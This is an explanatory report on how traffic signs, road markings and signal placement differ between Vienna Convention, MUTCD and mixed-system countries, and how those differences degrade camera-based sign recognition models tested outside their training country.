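# Country differences in traffic signs, road markings and signal placement, and how they affect driving perception

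## How a camera system reads signs, lines and lights, and what a border changes

Countries differ in how their traffic signs, road markings and traffic lights look and where they are placed. Most of Europe and part of Asia follow the 1968 UN Convention on Road Signs and Signals (the Vienna Convention). The United States has its own standard, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), and some countries combine elements of both. Cars now use cameras to read many of these signs, markings and lights, for driver assistance such as speed-limit warnings and for automated driving.

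Camera systems use models trained on photographs that people have labelled. The source country is where the photographs come from, and the target country is where the model is tested or used. When the two differ, the model can miss a sign, line or light, or detect it but label it wrongly. Which error occurs depends on which processing step the foreign design disrupts.

### From picture to instruction

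Sign recognition has two core steps, detection and classification. This division was already standard when Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi wrote *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (2015). The detector scans the whole image and outputs bounding boxes, each with a confidence score. The classifier takes the part of the image inside a box and outputs a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Some networks do both steps at once.

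*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes each step of a system for Indian roads. Its detector draws boxes around signs without identifying their type. The system discards boxes smaller than 15 by 15 pixels, adds a margin around the rest, resizes each crop to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a classifier, which assigns one of 41 sign classes. The size limit excludes many distant signs, since a sign 200 m away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026).

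A moving car films the same sign many times, and without tracking, the system would report each detection as a new sign. Tracking links the detections that belong to one physical sign and lets the system combine several readings of it. In the Indian system, each tracked sign keeps its last five labels. A label becomes fixed once it appears at least three times with a mean confidence above 0.6, and another label can replace it only if it appears three times with a clearly higher mean confidence. On video of dense night-time traffic, this raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. Voting among the recent labels without fixing one raised accuracy to only 65.17%.

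The last step is assignment, which means deciding whether a sign applies to the car and the lane it is in. A system may correctly detect a speed limit sign on a parallel service road, but that limit does not apply to the car. Lazar and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm tested two assignment rules on the company's own recordings. The first rule marks a sign as relevant if it stands within 5 m of the nearest lane. It caught 89% of the relevant signs, but only 54% of the signs it marked were relevant. The second rule also required the sign to lie inside a polygon drawn from the lanes, which raised the 54% to 64% and still caught 89% of the relevant signs. *SignEye* (2024) goes further and assigns the separate panels of a sign, matching one panel to one lane, or several panels to one road. Rules of this kind rely on assumptions about where signs stand, so a distance that suits one country's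 roads may not suit another's.

### Lines and lights

A sign fits in a box, but a lane line runs from the bonnet towards the horizon, so lane detectors usually output a curve, either as a row of points along the line or as the coefficients of a polynomial. Only some also label the line's colour (white or yellow) or type (solid, broken or double). Across a border, a detector that outputs only curves may miss a line whose paint or spacing looks unfamiliar. It cannot mislabel a yellow line as white, but its output also cannot support any rule that depends on colour.

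Arrows and stop lines on the road surface are closer to signs. *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018) describes a system that looks for them in the car's own lane. The system recognises a stop line by its ratio of width to height, compares other marks with templates of the eight arrows in Brazil's national manual, and labels the rest "unknown". According to the paper, a general system for reading such marks is hard to build because each country can have its own symbols and rules for using them.

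The system processes traffic lights in the same sequence as signs. Mishra and colleagues expect their system to work for lights once an engineer has retrained the models and adjusted the thresholds, though they did not test this. The rule that holds a label steady against noise seems certain to need adjusting, because a light can change as the car approaches and the rule could delay the system's switch from green to red. Assignment is also harder, because a junction may show several lights at once. Some countries place the main signal on the driver's own side of the junction, near the stop line (a near-side signal), and others place it beyond the junction (a far-side signal). A system may read the colour of every lamp correctly and still respond to the wrong one.

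### How tests measure errors

Top-1 accuracy, the usual score for a classifier, is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is the right one. A classifier that gets 170 of 200 sign crops right has a top-1 accuracy of 85%. The measure does not reflect how confident each answer was, and it excludes signs the detector missed because it is calculated only on signs that have already been found. Some authors use "accuracy" differently. Mishra and colleagues divide the number of signs their system both located and labelled correctly by the number of signs in the video, so a missed sign lowers the figure.

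Precision and recall measure how well a detector finds signs. Suppose a set of images contains 100 signs, and a detector draws 90 boxes, of which 72 fall on a sign. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, 72/90 = 0.80. Recall is the share of signs found, 72/100 = 0.72. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) = 0.76, which stays low if either number is low.

Both numbers depend on the confidence threshold the user sets for accepting a box. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by summarising precision over all levels of recall. For example, a detector looking for four stop signs draws five boxes, which are right, right, wrong, right and wrong in order of falling confidence. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds the first sign, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It misses the fourth sign, which counts as zero. AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or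 about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. If AP is 0.69 for stop signs, 0.91 for give-way signs and 0.50 for speed limits, mAP is 0.70. Rare and common classes count equally, and classes outside the list are ignored. An mAP computed over the source country's classes can therefore be high in a target country even when many of the signs there are not on the list.

Whether a predicted box counts as right also depends on convention. Testers divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). On a sign of 10 by 10 pixels, a box of the same size drawn three pixels to one side has an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54, so it passes at the common threshold of 0.50 but fails at 0.55. Some authors report AP at 0.50 alone, while others report the average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. One detector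 that Lazar and colleagues trained scored 0.78 by the first method and 0.55 by the second on the same European images. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same convention.

### Three changes at a border

Machine-learning theory describes a classification task with three objects, and crossing a border can change each of them. The input distribution, P(x), is how often each kind of image x turns up. The label set, Y, contains the possible labels. The labelling rule, P(y|x), is the probability that an image x carries the label y.

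| Change | Technical name | Input distribution | Label set | Labelling rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance | Covariate shift | Differs | Same | Same | A stop sign reads ALTO instead of STOP |
| New class | Label-set shift, semantic shift | Differs | Target has extra labels | No rule learned for the extra labels | A kangaroo warning, for a model trained in Europe |
| Changed meaning | Concept shift | Same in the pure case | Same | Differs | A "50" in a red ring means km/h in Germany, mph in Britain |

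*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines the first and third. Under covariate shift, P(x) differs between training and test while P(y|x) stays fixed; under concept shift, P(y|x) differs while P(x) stays fixed. The paper calls concept shift the hardest kind that researchers had yet tackled. Its definitions assume a fixed list of classes, so they don't cover a sign missing from that list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) covers that case as semantic shift, where the label set differs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference between a new category and a changed appearance with a car that meets its first bicycle and a car that drives at night among familiar things.

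Whether a foreign sign counts as a changed appearance or a new class depends on the label list, so the boundary is less firm than the table suggests. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) sorts signs from around the world into 313 classes and gives separate classes to signs that share a meaning but look different. A foreign design for a familiar message is a new class under such a list, but a changed appearance under a list organised by message alone. Two studies of the same pair of countries could therefore report different shares of new classes only because their label lists differ.

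There is also a mathematical difficulty, because we can say that the labelling rule "stayed the same" for an image x only if images like x occur in both countries. If a design never occurs in the source country, there is no source rule to compare, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual point-by-point definitions then cannot be applied. In practice, it is enough to ask of each sign whether its message is on the model's list and whether its design already stands for something else on that list.

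When signs look different, the detector can miss them, and the classifier can misread them. Møgelmose and colleagues argued that US signs, many of them white rectangles with text, resemble European ones so little that any detector would need retraining. Performance can also drop across a wider range of countries even when the sensors are identical. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on images from 14 European countries, and its average precision (AP) fell from 0.55 to 0.38 on recordings from more than 60 countries.

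### Why a new sign gets a confident wrong label

Most sign classifiers are closed-set, meaning they must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. The network turns the image into a list of features, then turns those features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which always add up to 1.

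Softmax confidence measures which known class fits best relative to the others, and does not establish that any of them fits, as Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. For example, a model with three classes might see a sign that belongs to none of them. If the logits are 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first class 94%. If they are −6, −9 and −10, softmax still gives the first class 94%, because only the differences between logits matter. In the second case the sign matched every class poorly, but the softmax output doesn't show this.

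An obvious remedy is to reject answers below some level of confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helps somewhat but does not solve the problem. It fails most often when an unknown class resembles a known one, because their features overlap. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this pattern. Road signs are prone to this failure because designers draw them in families with a few shapes and colours, so a warning triangle with an unfamiliar animal differs from a known triangle only in its small central picture.

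Better image features do not remove the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues replaced an older network with a stronger one in a test on aircraft photographs, the share of known aircraft that the classifier accepted and named correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. But among images of unknown aircraft that received a confidence of at least 0.9, the share accepted as known also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. These percentages cannot be assumed to hold for road signs, but the mechanism does not depend on what the photographs show.

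Mishra and colleagues tested the Indian system on a video that mixed familiar signs in unusual forms with signs outside the training list. Accuracy was 37%, against 75% in dense traffic, while detection fell much less (mAP of 59% against 73%). The researchers identify confident misclassification of unknown signs as the main failure. The comparison is rough, since the signs in the harder video were also smaller on average, and the test did not involve crossing a border. In one error, the classifier labelled a decorative blue board a direction sign with 0.89 confidence, well above the 0.6 needed to fix a label. Voting over frames removes random errors, but it reinforces the wrong label when a board looks like a direction sign in every frame.

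### What more photographs can and cannot repair

An invented example shows how the three changes combine. In a target country, 30% of the signs that a car passes belong to new classes. The model mislabels all of these and labels 80% of the other signs correctly, so its total accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If another 5% of all signs are familiar designs with a different meaning, the model gives them their old labels, which no longer apply, and useful accuracy drops to 0.65 × 0.8 = 52%.

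The same model could score 80%, 56% or 52%, depending on the test. It scores 80% if testers drop the new classes from the test set and label the rest by appearance, 56% if they keep the new classes but still label by appearance, and 52% if they score by local meaning.

The developers could now collect more varied photographs of the classes already on the list, showing faded signs, other typefaces and other weather. This addresses changes in appearance and may work well. If it raises the 80% to 95%, useful accuracy rises to about 62%. Even a perfect score on the known classes would raise it only to 65%, because the other 35% of signs belong to classes that are not on the list.

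New classes must be added to the label list, with an example or description of each new sign, or the model needs at least a way to decline to answer. When the same sign means different things in different countries, no set of photographs can solve the problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, because such changes happen outside the learning procedure. For example, if a developer pools equal numbers of German and British photographs of the "50" disc and labels each with its unit, identical discs are labelled "50 km/h" half the time and "50 mph" the other half. From the disc alone, a model can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5. If the label is just "speed limit 50", the classifier is right in both countries and the mistake occurs later, when other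 software attaches a unit. In either case the system needs the country as a separate input, for instance from satellite positioning and a map.

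## The Vienna Convention and MUTCD sign systems

The Vienna Convention is a treaty that sets common rules and lets each country draw up its own catalogue of signs, while the MUTCD is a national manual with finished designs. When a camera system is moved from one to the other, most of the differences are in how signs look or in classes of sign that are new to the system. Differences in what a sign means are rarer, and some of them occur between countries that both follow the Convention.

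### The Convention's classes of sign

The *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968) sorts signs into danger warnings, regulatory signs and informative signs, and divides the regulatory signs into four groups. Under Article 8, each class has characteristic shapes and colours, and symbols replace words wherever possible.

| Class | Usual design |
|---|---|
| Danger warning | Triangle with a red border, or yellow diamond with a thin dark border |
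| Priority | Each sign has its own outline: inverted triangle for give way, octagon for stop, diamond with a yellow centre for priority road |
| Prohibitory | White or yellow circle with a red border |
| Mandatory | Blue circle with a white symbol |
| Special regulation | Rectangle, often blue, for motorways, pedestrian crossings and similar |
| Informative | Rectangle, in colours that vary by country |

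The shape and color of a sign can help a classifier as well as a driver. A model trained without any falling-rocks signs could still classify one as a warning by its red-bordered triangle, if its training labels covered the whole warning class as well as individual signs.

Seventy-five states are parties to the Vienna Convention, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* status record. Membership is only a rough guide to the signs a country uses. Spain and the United Kingdom signed in 1968 and never ratified, yet both use red-bordered triangles and circles much as their neighbours do. Chile ratified the convention, but its warning signs are yellow diamonds like those in the United States.

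### What the Convention leaves open

The Vienna Convention allows two shapes for danger warning signs, a triangle (model Aa) and a diamond (model Ab), and each country must choose one for its whole territory. *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), a draft revision from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), prints the existing descriptions alongside the proposed changes. The triangle is white or yellow with a red border, with sides normally about 0.90 m long. The diamond is yellow with a black or dark blue rim, with sides normally about 0.60 m long. Their areas are almost equal (0.35 and 0.36 m²), so if a detector trained on triangles misses diamonds at the same distance, size is an unlikely reason.

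According to the United Nations treaty record, 46 of the 47 states with a clear entry chose the triangle for warning signs, and only Chile chose the diamond. The Convention also permits two stop sign designs. Forty-two of the 47 states chose the red octagon. Bahrain, Cuba, Pakistan, San Marino and Senegal chose the alternative, a white or yellow circle with a red border, containing a red inverted triangle and the word STOP in dark letters.

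Two countries that use the same sign model may still draw its symbols differently. Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* lets a state modify a symbol as long as the symbol keeps its "essential characteristics", a phrase missing from the treaty's list of definitions. Some symbols are meant to vary. According to UNECE, the animal on a warning sign should be the one drivers most often encounter locally, so it could be an elk in one country and a camel in another. A steep-descent sign can show the gradient as a percentage or as a ratio such as 1:10, and the existing text also offers an alternative symbol. Many symbols may face left or right.

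The wording on signs also varies. Inscriptions appear in the national language, with other languages optional, and the stop octagon can carry STOP or a local word such as DUR in Türkiye. The Convention prescribes no typeface, which matters most for speed limit signs, because only the numerals distinguish one limit from another. Signs can also vary within a country, because electronic signs may show a dark symbol as a light one on a dark background, as long as any red stays red. A speed limit can therefore appear as white numerals on black inside a red ring.

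These differences all change a sign's appearance, but Article 3 also makes new classes of sign inevitable. It does not require states to adopt every sign, and it asks them to limit the number of types to what is strictly necessary. Where the Convention has no sign for a message, a country may invent one, provided the design fits the system and does not already have another meaning in the treaty. Two neighbouring parties can therefore each have signs that the other lacks.

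A state that joins the Vienna Convention has four years to replace or supplement any sign that looks like a Convention sign but has a different meaning, and 15 years to replace signs that fail to conform in other ways. These deadlines apply only to parties to the Convention and only to the signs it prescribes.

### The 1971 European Agreement and the 2026 amendments

European states narrowed the Vienna Convention's choices in a supplementary treaty, the European Agreement of 1 May 1971. Its parties must use triangles rather than diamonds for warnings, and octagonal rather than circular stop signs. Background colour and drawing style may still differ. For example, warning triangles have a yellow background in Sweden and Finland and a white one in Germany and France.

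The Agreement also specifies how to give advance warning of a stop sign. France's reservation in the United Nations treaty record describes the European practice as a give-way triangle above a panel showing the word STOP and the distance. Austria, Finland and Luxembourg describe the same arrangement, and Germany and Sweden apply the Agreement's paragraph on it. Switzerland and Liechtenstein reserved the right to use the stop sign itself with a distance panel. In both versions, the main sign alone gives the wrong instruction for that spot. A recogniser that reads the triangle but ignores the panel reports "give way" when the driver will have to stop ahead, and one that ignores the panel below a Swiss stop sign reports a stop too early. The system can avoid both mistakes from the image alone if it reads the sign and panel together.

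A large revision will soon remove some of the remaining options from the Convention. Lithuania and Luxembourg proposed it, and the UN circulated it in May 2025 as *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025), together with a parallel revision of the European Agreement. Under the amendment procedure, a proposal passes unless at least a third of the parties reject it or request a conference within twelve months. According to the UN's notice of acceptance, *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026), the changes enter into force on 12 November 2026 for every party except Chile and the Netherlands, which rejected them.

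*Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a summary on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap, lists two changes that matter for recognition. The overhaul removes the circular stop sign and a second form of mandatory sign, common in Latin America, that has a red border instead of a blue background. The diamond warning sign remains. The summary names only Cuba and Pakistan as affected by the first change, although five governments once notified the UN that they had chosen the circular stop sign. Notifications can be decades old, so the UN list is better evidence of what each government chose when it joined than of the signs on its roads today.

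According to the same forum discussion, the Netherlands agreed with the revision in principle but wanted more time, while Chile objected to the procedure and raised safety concerns about particular drawings. One contributor assumes that options were removed to help sign-recognition systems. That may be right, but that reason does not appear in the UN notices. Developers will need the older designs for some years in any case, because existing signs will not all be replaced as soon as a treaty amendment takes effect.

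### The MUTCD

The Federal Highway Administration, the US government's road agency, published the 11th edition of the MUTCD on 19 December 2023. The edition took effect on 18 January 2024, and federal rules gave the states until 18 January 2026 to make it their legal standard. A state can adopt the manual as it stands, add a supplement, or issue its own manual in substantial conformance with the federal one, as California and Texas have long done. "US signs" is therefore a slightly imprecise label for a data set, especially one collected in a single state, although signs differ much less between states than between the United States and Europe.

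The MUTCD has three main groups of signs. Regulatory signs are mostly upright white rectangles with black lettering. Warning signs are mostly yellow diamonds with black symbols or words. Guide signs are rectangles, green for directions, blue for services such as fuel, and brown for recreation and places of cultural interest. Roadworks warnings are orange diamonds, and school signs are fluorescent yellow-green.

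Shape also conveys meaning in the MUTCD system, but it more often identifies a single message than a class of signs. Only a stop sign may be an octagon, and only a yield sign (the US name for give way) may be a triangle with its point down. A sideways pennant marks the start of a no-passing zone. The circle, which indicates prohibition or obligation across Europe, is used in the United States for one particular warning, that a railway crossing is ahead. This sign has a black X and the letters RR on a yellow background.

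The greater difference is that US signs rely more on words. Symbols such as a red ring with a slash over an arrow or a lorry are common on white panels, but many rules appear only as text, such as DO NOT PASS or RIGHT LANE MUST TURN RIGHT. These text signs share the same outline and colours, so a classifier has to tell them apart by their letters. The Indian system of Mishra and colleagues accepts crops as small as 15 pixels wide, which leaves 1.5 pixels for each character in a ten-character line. A red ring or a thick arrow would still be visible at that size. Models that depend on fine text will therefore tend to recognise a sign later, when the vehicle is closer, than models that can rely on a bold symbol.

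Words also make the US sign catalogue open-ended, because road authorities may put up a special word message where no standard sign fits a local condition. No fixed list of classes can cover all of these messages. *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals* points out that the 11th edition of the MUTCD added many more signs than it removed, which could give authorities less reason to invent their own. A recogniser therefore has more classes to learn but may encounter fewer signs outside its list.

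### Countries that mix the two

None of the individual countries in the next table is a party to the Convention. Each has taken some designs from the Convention or the same European tradition, and others from American practice.

| Country or region | Warning signs | Stop sign | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Yellow diamond | Red octagon, STOP | Red ring, with "km/h" below the number |
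| Japan | Yellow diamond | Red inverted triangle with Japanese text | Red ring, blue numerals |
| China | Yellow triangle with a black border | Red octagon with a Chinese character | Red ring, black numerals |
| Australia | Yellow diamond | Red octagon, STOP | Red ring on a white rectangle |
| Canada | Yellow diamond | Red octagon, STOP, ARRÊT or both | White rectangle, usually with MAXIMUM |
| Most of Latin America | Yellow diamond | Red octagon, PARE or ALTO | Red ring |
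| Southern Africa | White triangle with a red border | Red octagon, STOP | Red ring |

About ten southern African countries share a sign manual issued by the Southern African Development Community. Its permanent signs closely follow the Convention, while its temporary signs have a yellow background. Fewer sign shapes should be unfamiliar to a model trained in mainland Europe there than in Ireland, where warning signs are diamond-shaped.

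Classifying a whole country as "Vienna" or "MUTCD" predicts little about how well a model will perform there. Australia uses American-style warning signs but mostly European-style speed limit signs, so a detector trained on German data could find most of the speed limit signs there and miss most of the warning signs. Reporting results separately for warning, prohibition and priority signs would show this difference, which an average over all signs would hide.

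Japan's stop sign is an inverted triangle, the European shape for give way, but it has the solid red background and white lettering of a European stop sign. Japan also has a white inverted triangle with a red border that resembles the European give-way sign but carries text telling drivers to slow down. A model trained on European signs could misread either one. The text in the photograph distinguishes them, but a model can use it to identify the signs only if its developers included the Japanese signs among its classes.

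Canada poses a milder version of the same problem. Its rectangular and diamond-shaped signs look American, but its speed limits are in km/h, and some of its signs put a green ring around a permitted movement, which has no close match in the data a US-trained model learns from.

### Five messages side by side

The next table covers the use of a model trained on German photographs in the United States, assuming that signs are labelled by message, so "no overtaking" is one label whatever the sign looks like.

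| Message | Convention design | US design | Change for the German model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Red octagon, white STOP or local word | Red octagon, white STOP | Almost none |
| Give way | Inverted triangle, white or yellow, red border, no symbol | Inverted triangle, wide red border, YIELD in red | Slight changed appearance |
| Speed limit | Red-bordered circle around a number | White rectangle, SPEED LIMIT above a number | Changed appearance, and new classes for some numbers |
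| No overtaking | Red-bordered circle with two cars side by side | White rectangle, DO NOT PASS; yellow pennant, NO PASSING ZONE | Changed appearance, with no shared features |
| Curve | Triangle or yellow diamond with a bent line or arrow | Yellow diamond with a bent arrow | Changed appearance, and new classes if the list separates turns from curves |

Stop signs vary less between countries than any other sign, so they are a poor test of how well a model trained in one country will work in another. A European system that recognises American stop signs may still misread other American signs.

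US and German speed limit signs differ in their numbers as well as their design. US limits come in multiples of 5 mph, so signs for 25, 35, 45 and 55 are common. German limits normally end in zero, so a classifier with one class per German value has no class for 35. It may output 30, an error small enough to look plausible in a log. Software that finds the number and reads its digits separately would avoid this, because it doesn't need a class for each value.

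The two systems' signs for no overtaking mean the same thing but have no visual features in common. The case counts as a changed appearance because the label is on the list, but in practice it is close to a new class, since the model needs American examples or a description of the sign. The American sign, a yellow pennant, also stands on the left side of the road, whereas Article 6 of the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* normally places signs on the driver's own side (the right, in countries that drive on the right). A system that discards signs on the far side would lose the pennant even if its detector had found it.

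Sign catalogues may divide the same messages differently, as the signs for curves show. UNECE lists four bend signs, which cover a bend to the left, a bend to the right, and a series of two or more bends starting to the left or to the right. The MUTCD separates sharp turns from gentler curves at an advisory speed of 30 mph and has another sign for a winding road. Converting US labels to European ones is simple, because "turn" and "curve" both become "bend". A German "bend" label does not contain enough information to choose between the US classes, so a tester who scores a model trained on German labels against US labels first has to merge the US classes.

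A US-trained model has the reverse of these problems in Germany. It also has an extra difficulty because it has learned that circular signs are rare and that most rules are on rectangular ones, while most German streets have red-bordered circles for prohibitions and blue circles for obligations.

### Yellow diamonds

A yellow diamond means a hazard in the United States and priority over side roads in much of Europe. This is probably the best-known conflict between the two systems, though most of the ambiguity disappears when the designs are compared side by side. The European priority-road sign has a yellow square at its centre, surrounded by a white band and a thin black rim, with no symbol. The US warning sign is yellow almost to the edge and carries a black symbol or words. Drivers can use these details to tell the signs apart at close range.

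At long range, a classifier may confuse an American warning sign with the European "priority road" sign. On a sign 10 pixels wide, a band that takes up a tenth of the width covers only one pixel, and the symbol may blur into the yellow. A classifier trained in Germany is also biased toward "priority road", since that is the only yellow diamond in its training data and German warning signs are triangles. This confusion is not a true change of meaning as described in the first section, because the two signs have different designs. Adding American examples to the training data would let the model learn the difference.

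US road authorities mark some obstructions in or beside the roadway with a plain yellow diamond, which resembles the priority-road sign more closely than other US warning signs do. It has no symbol and differs from the priority-road sign mainly in lacking the white band. A viewer can still tell the two apart in a sharp image or if the obstruction is visible. In a blurred crop, the country is better evidence of which sign it is than the sign's appearance.

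### A "50" in a red ring

A speed limit sign reading "50" means 50 km/h in Germany but 50 mph (about 80 km/h) in Britain. The Vienna Convention allows this because its annex on signs has each country give the limit in the unit it commonly uses and makes printing the unit optional. The two signs can be identical for practical purposes. Their typefaces differ slightly, and a model trained on both countries might learn to use that difference, but worn signs and small image crops would make this unreliable.

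Some speed limit signs make the unit clear. Irish signs have "km/h" below the number, which helps at the border with Northern Ireland, where limits are in mph. The number can also be enough. British limits on public roads normally run from 20 to 70 mph in steps of ten, so a limit of 100 or 120 must be in km/h. But 30, 50 and 70 are among the most common limits in both units, so a perception system must use the country to interpret them.

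The US–Canadian border poses less of a problem because American signs use the words SPEED LIMIT and Canadian ones usually use MAXIMUM. The full sign therefore normally shows whether the limit is in mph or km/h. A system that keeps only the number loses this information, which leaves the unit ambiguous.

Some similar signs have different meanings in different countries. In Britain, a white disc with a black diagonal band means that the national speed limit applies. Under the Convention, the same kind of disc marks the end of local prohibitions, and many continental countries draw the band as several thin lines. A model can often tell the designs apart, but the speed limit that then applies still depends on the country and the type of road.

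### Red rings with and without a slash

Europeans learn to read a red ring as a prohibition. In Germany, a bicycle inside a plain red ring means no cycling, but in Brazil a nearly identical sign marks a route reserved for bicycles. Brazil's no-cycling sign adds a red slash through the bicycle. The two countries' lorry signs conflict in the same way.

A sign with a slash is a prohibition in Germany, Brazil and the United States. Without a slash, it can be a prohibition or an obligation depending on the country, and a sharper image won't show which. A model trained on US signs would have learned neither convention, because US prohibitions of this kind have the slash. It might well label a plain ring with a bicycle as "no bicycles", which would be right in Germany but wrong in Brazil.

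Turn-arrow signs are less likely to be confused between the two regions. In much of Latin America, a plain red ring around a right-turn arrow means drivers must turn right. European countries put that message on a blue disc and mark forbidden turns with a slash. A model trained on European signs may not recognise the Latin American sign, but Europe has no identical sign with the opposite meaning.

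The amended Convention will no longer permit red-bordered mandatory signs, which would eventually remove the ambiguity if every country complied. That seems unlikely in Latin America, where the ambiguity matters. Chile rejected the amendments, and Brazil never ratified the treaty. *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals* predicts that other countries in the region will put consistency with their neighbours first.

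### Differences the camera cannot see

The colours of direction signs also vary between countries. Germany and France use blue for motorways, while Italy uses green for motorways and blue for ordinary main roads. Cyprus, Sweden and Switzerland have reservations in the United Nations treaty record that allow or require green for signs the Convention originally made blue. A driving system therefore needs information about which country it is in to identify a motorway from sign colour alone. Road numbers and motorway symbols often resolve the ambiguity when they are legible.

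Another reservation, from Finland, concerns the legal effect of a place-name sign. The sign corresponds to one of the Convention's signs for entering a built-up area, where many countries apply a lower speed limit. In Finland it gives only the name of the place, and a separate symbol marks the built-up area. Software that treats every place-name sign as the start of a town speed limit could therefore apply the limit wrongly in Finland, even if the recogniser labels the sign correctly.

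Switzerland and Liechtenstein reserved the right to let drivers overtake vehicles with a top speed limited to 30 km/h even where there is a no-overtaking sign. The sign keeps its usual design and label, so a test of recognition accuracy would show no error. The exception exists only in national law, and a driving system has to get it from there.

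## Sign recognisers trained in one or two countries and tested in others

Researchers can measure how accurately a recogniser classifies foreign signs by training it on one country's signs and testing it on another's. In one large test, conventional networks trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs classified about three-quarters of Belgian signs correctly, but only 20% to 26% of American ones. American signs look less like the training signs, but the photographs also differ in ways unrelated to sign design, so it is hard to tell how much each difference lowered accuracy.

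### Detectors retrained on American signs

By 2013, detectors were nearly perfect on German signs. One entry in the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark competition found every prohibitory sign without a false alarm, and the team behind it suggested that the problem was largely solved. In *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014) asked whether the same method would work on American signs.

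The method, Integral Channel Features, splits a photograph into ten layers. Three hold colour, one holds edge strength and six hold edges running in particular directions. The program slides a small window over the image at many scales and adds up the values in rectangles inside it. A set of simple decision trees then uses these sums to determine whether the window contains a sign.

The researchers trained the detector on LISA, a public dataset of American signs from Southern California, and tested it on new recordings from the same region. In 2015 Møgelmose and colleagues repeated the test with high-resolution training footage and a step that evens out contrast. They also tested a second detector, Aggregate Channel Features, which replaces the rectangles with sums over blocks of pixels. The scores in the last two columns are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure close to average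 precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| US sign group | Signs found, 2014 | False alarms per image, 2014 | Score, 2014 | Score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 93.6% | 0.09 | 97.5 | 96.1 |
| Warning (yellow diamond) | 89.2% | 0.09 | 94.4 | 99.0 |
| No turn | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 96.2 |
| Speed limit | 47.7% | 1.64 | 23.5 | Below 90 |

In 2015, the second detector scored between 98.4 and 100 on German signs. It did nearly as well on American signs with a strong colour or outline, but still had difficulty with speed limit signs, which are white rectangles. Their lack of colour explains this better than a shortage of examples. The first detector failed completely on speed limit signs when the researchers gave it only the colour layers, and the training set had 750 images of speed limit signs but only 185 of no-turn signs.

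In both studies, the researchers retrained the detector on American examples. Their results therefore show that a method developed for European signs works less well on white rectangles even with local training data. A detector trained only on German signs would presumably do worse, but neither study tested one in the United States.

The two studies also show that a score can change a great deal while the signs stay the same. In 2014 the training images came from older recordings, mostly at low resolution and from several cars, while the test images came from a newer camera. In 2015 both came from the new recordings, which the team made around San Diego with one car and one camera in dry weather. The researchers describe their 2015 result on speed limit signs as better than any before it, including their own 23.5. The method had also improved, so the footage explains only part of the gain.

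### Ten datasets and 46 shared classes

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *TSCLIP*, tested sign recognition across countries. They combined ten public datasets, nine from single countries and one from around the world, into a benchmark called CRTS. Each dataset had its own list of classes, so they picked 46 common signs, such as stop, no parking and no overtaking, and gave each the same name in every dataset. The benchmark has about 191,000 images, all cropped to the sign.

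The shared list makes the scores comparable, but it also removes every sign that has no counterpart elsewhere. The test therefore measures only how well recognisers handle differences in the appearance of shared signs. The American data covers only 27 of the 46 shared classes.

No single dataset contains all 46 classes, so the researchers trained each model on two datasets and tested it on the other eight. In the first experiment, the training data came from China and Slovenia. The table gives top-1 accuracy for six conventional networks, the researchers' model TSCLIP, and CLIP, which TSCLIP builds on. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with text, and the CLIP column shows how well it classified signs without further training.

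| Test data | Shared classes present | Images | Six conventional networks | CLIP without sign training | TSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 26 | 11,198 | 65–75% | 30% | 89% |
| Germany | 31 | 35,939 | 57–73% | 28% | 87% |
| India | 41 | 3,723 | 61–69% | 29% | 81% |
| Russia | 44 | 56,138 | 57–70% | 13% | 81% |
| Belgium | 36 | 4,194 | 73–75% | 10% | 79% |
| Turkey | 43 | 9,663 | 33–43% | 9% | 72% |
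| Worldwide | 45 | 37,053 | 46–53% | 19% | 67% |
| United States | 27 | 15,393 | 20–26% | 27% | 54% |

The best conventional result was 75%, in Belgium, which is poor given that the model had learned every class of sign in the test. All the networks did worst on American signs. TSCLIP roughly doubled the American score but still got nearly half of those signs wrong.

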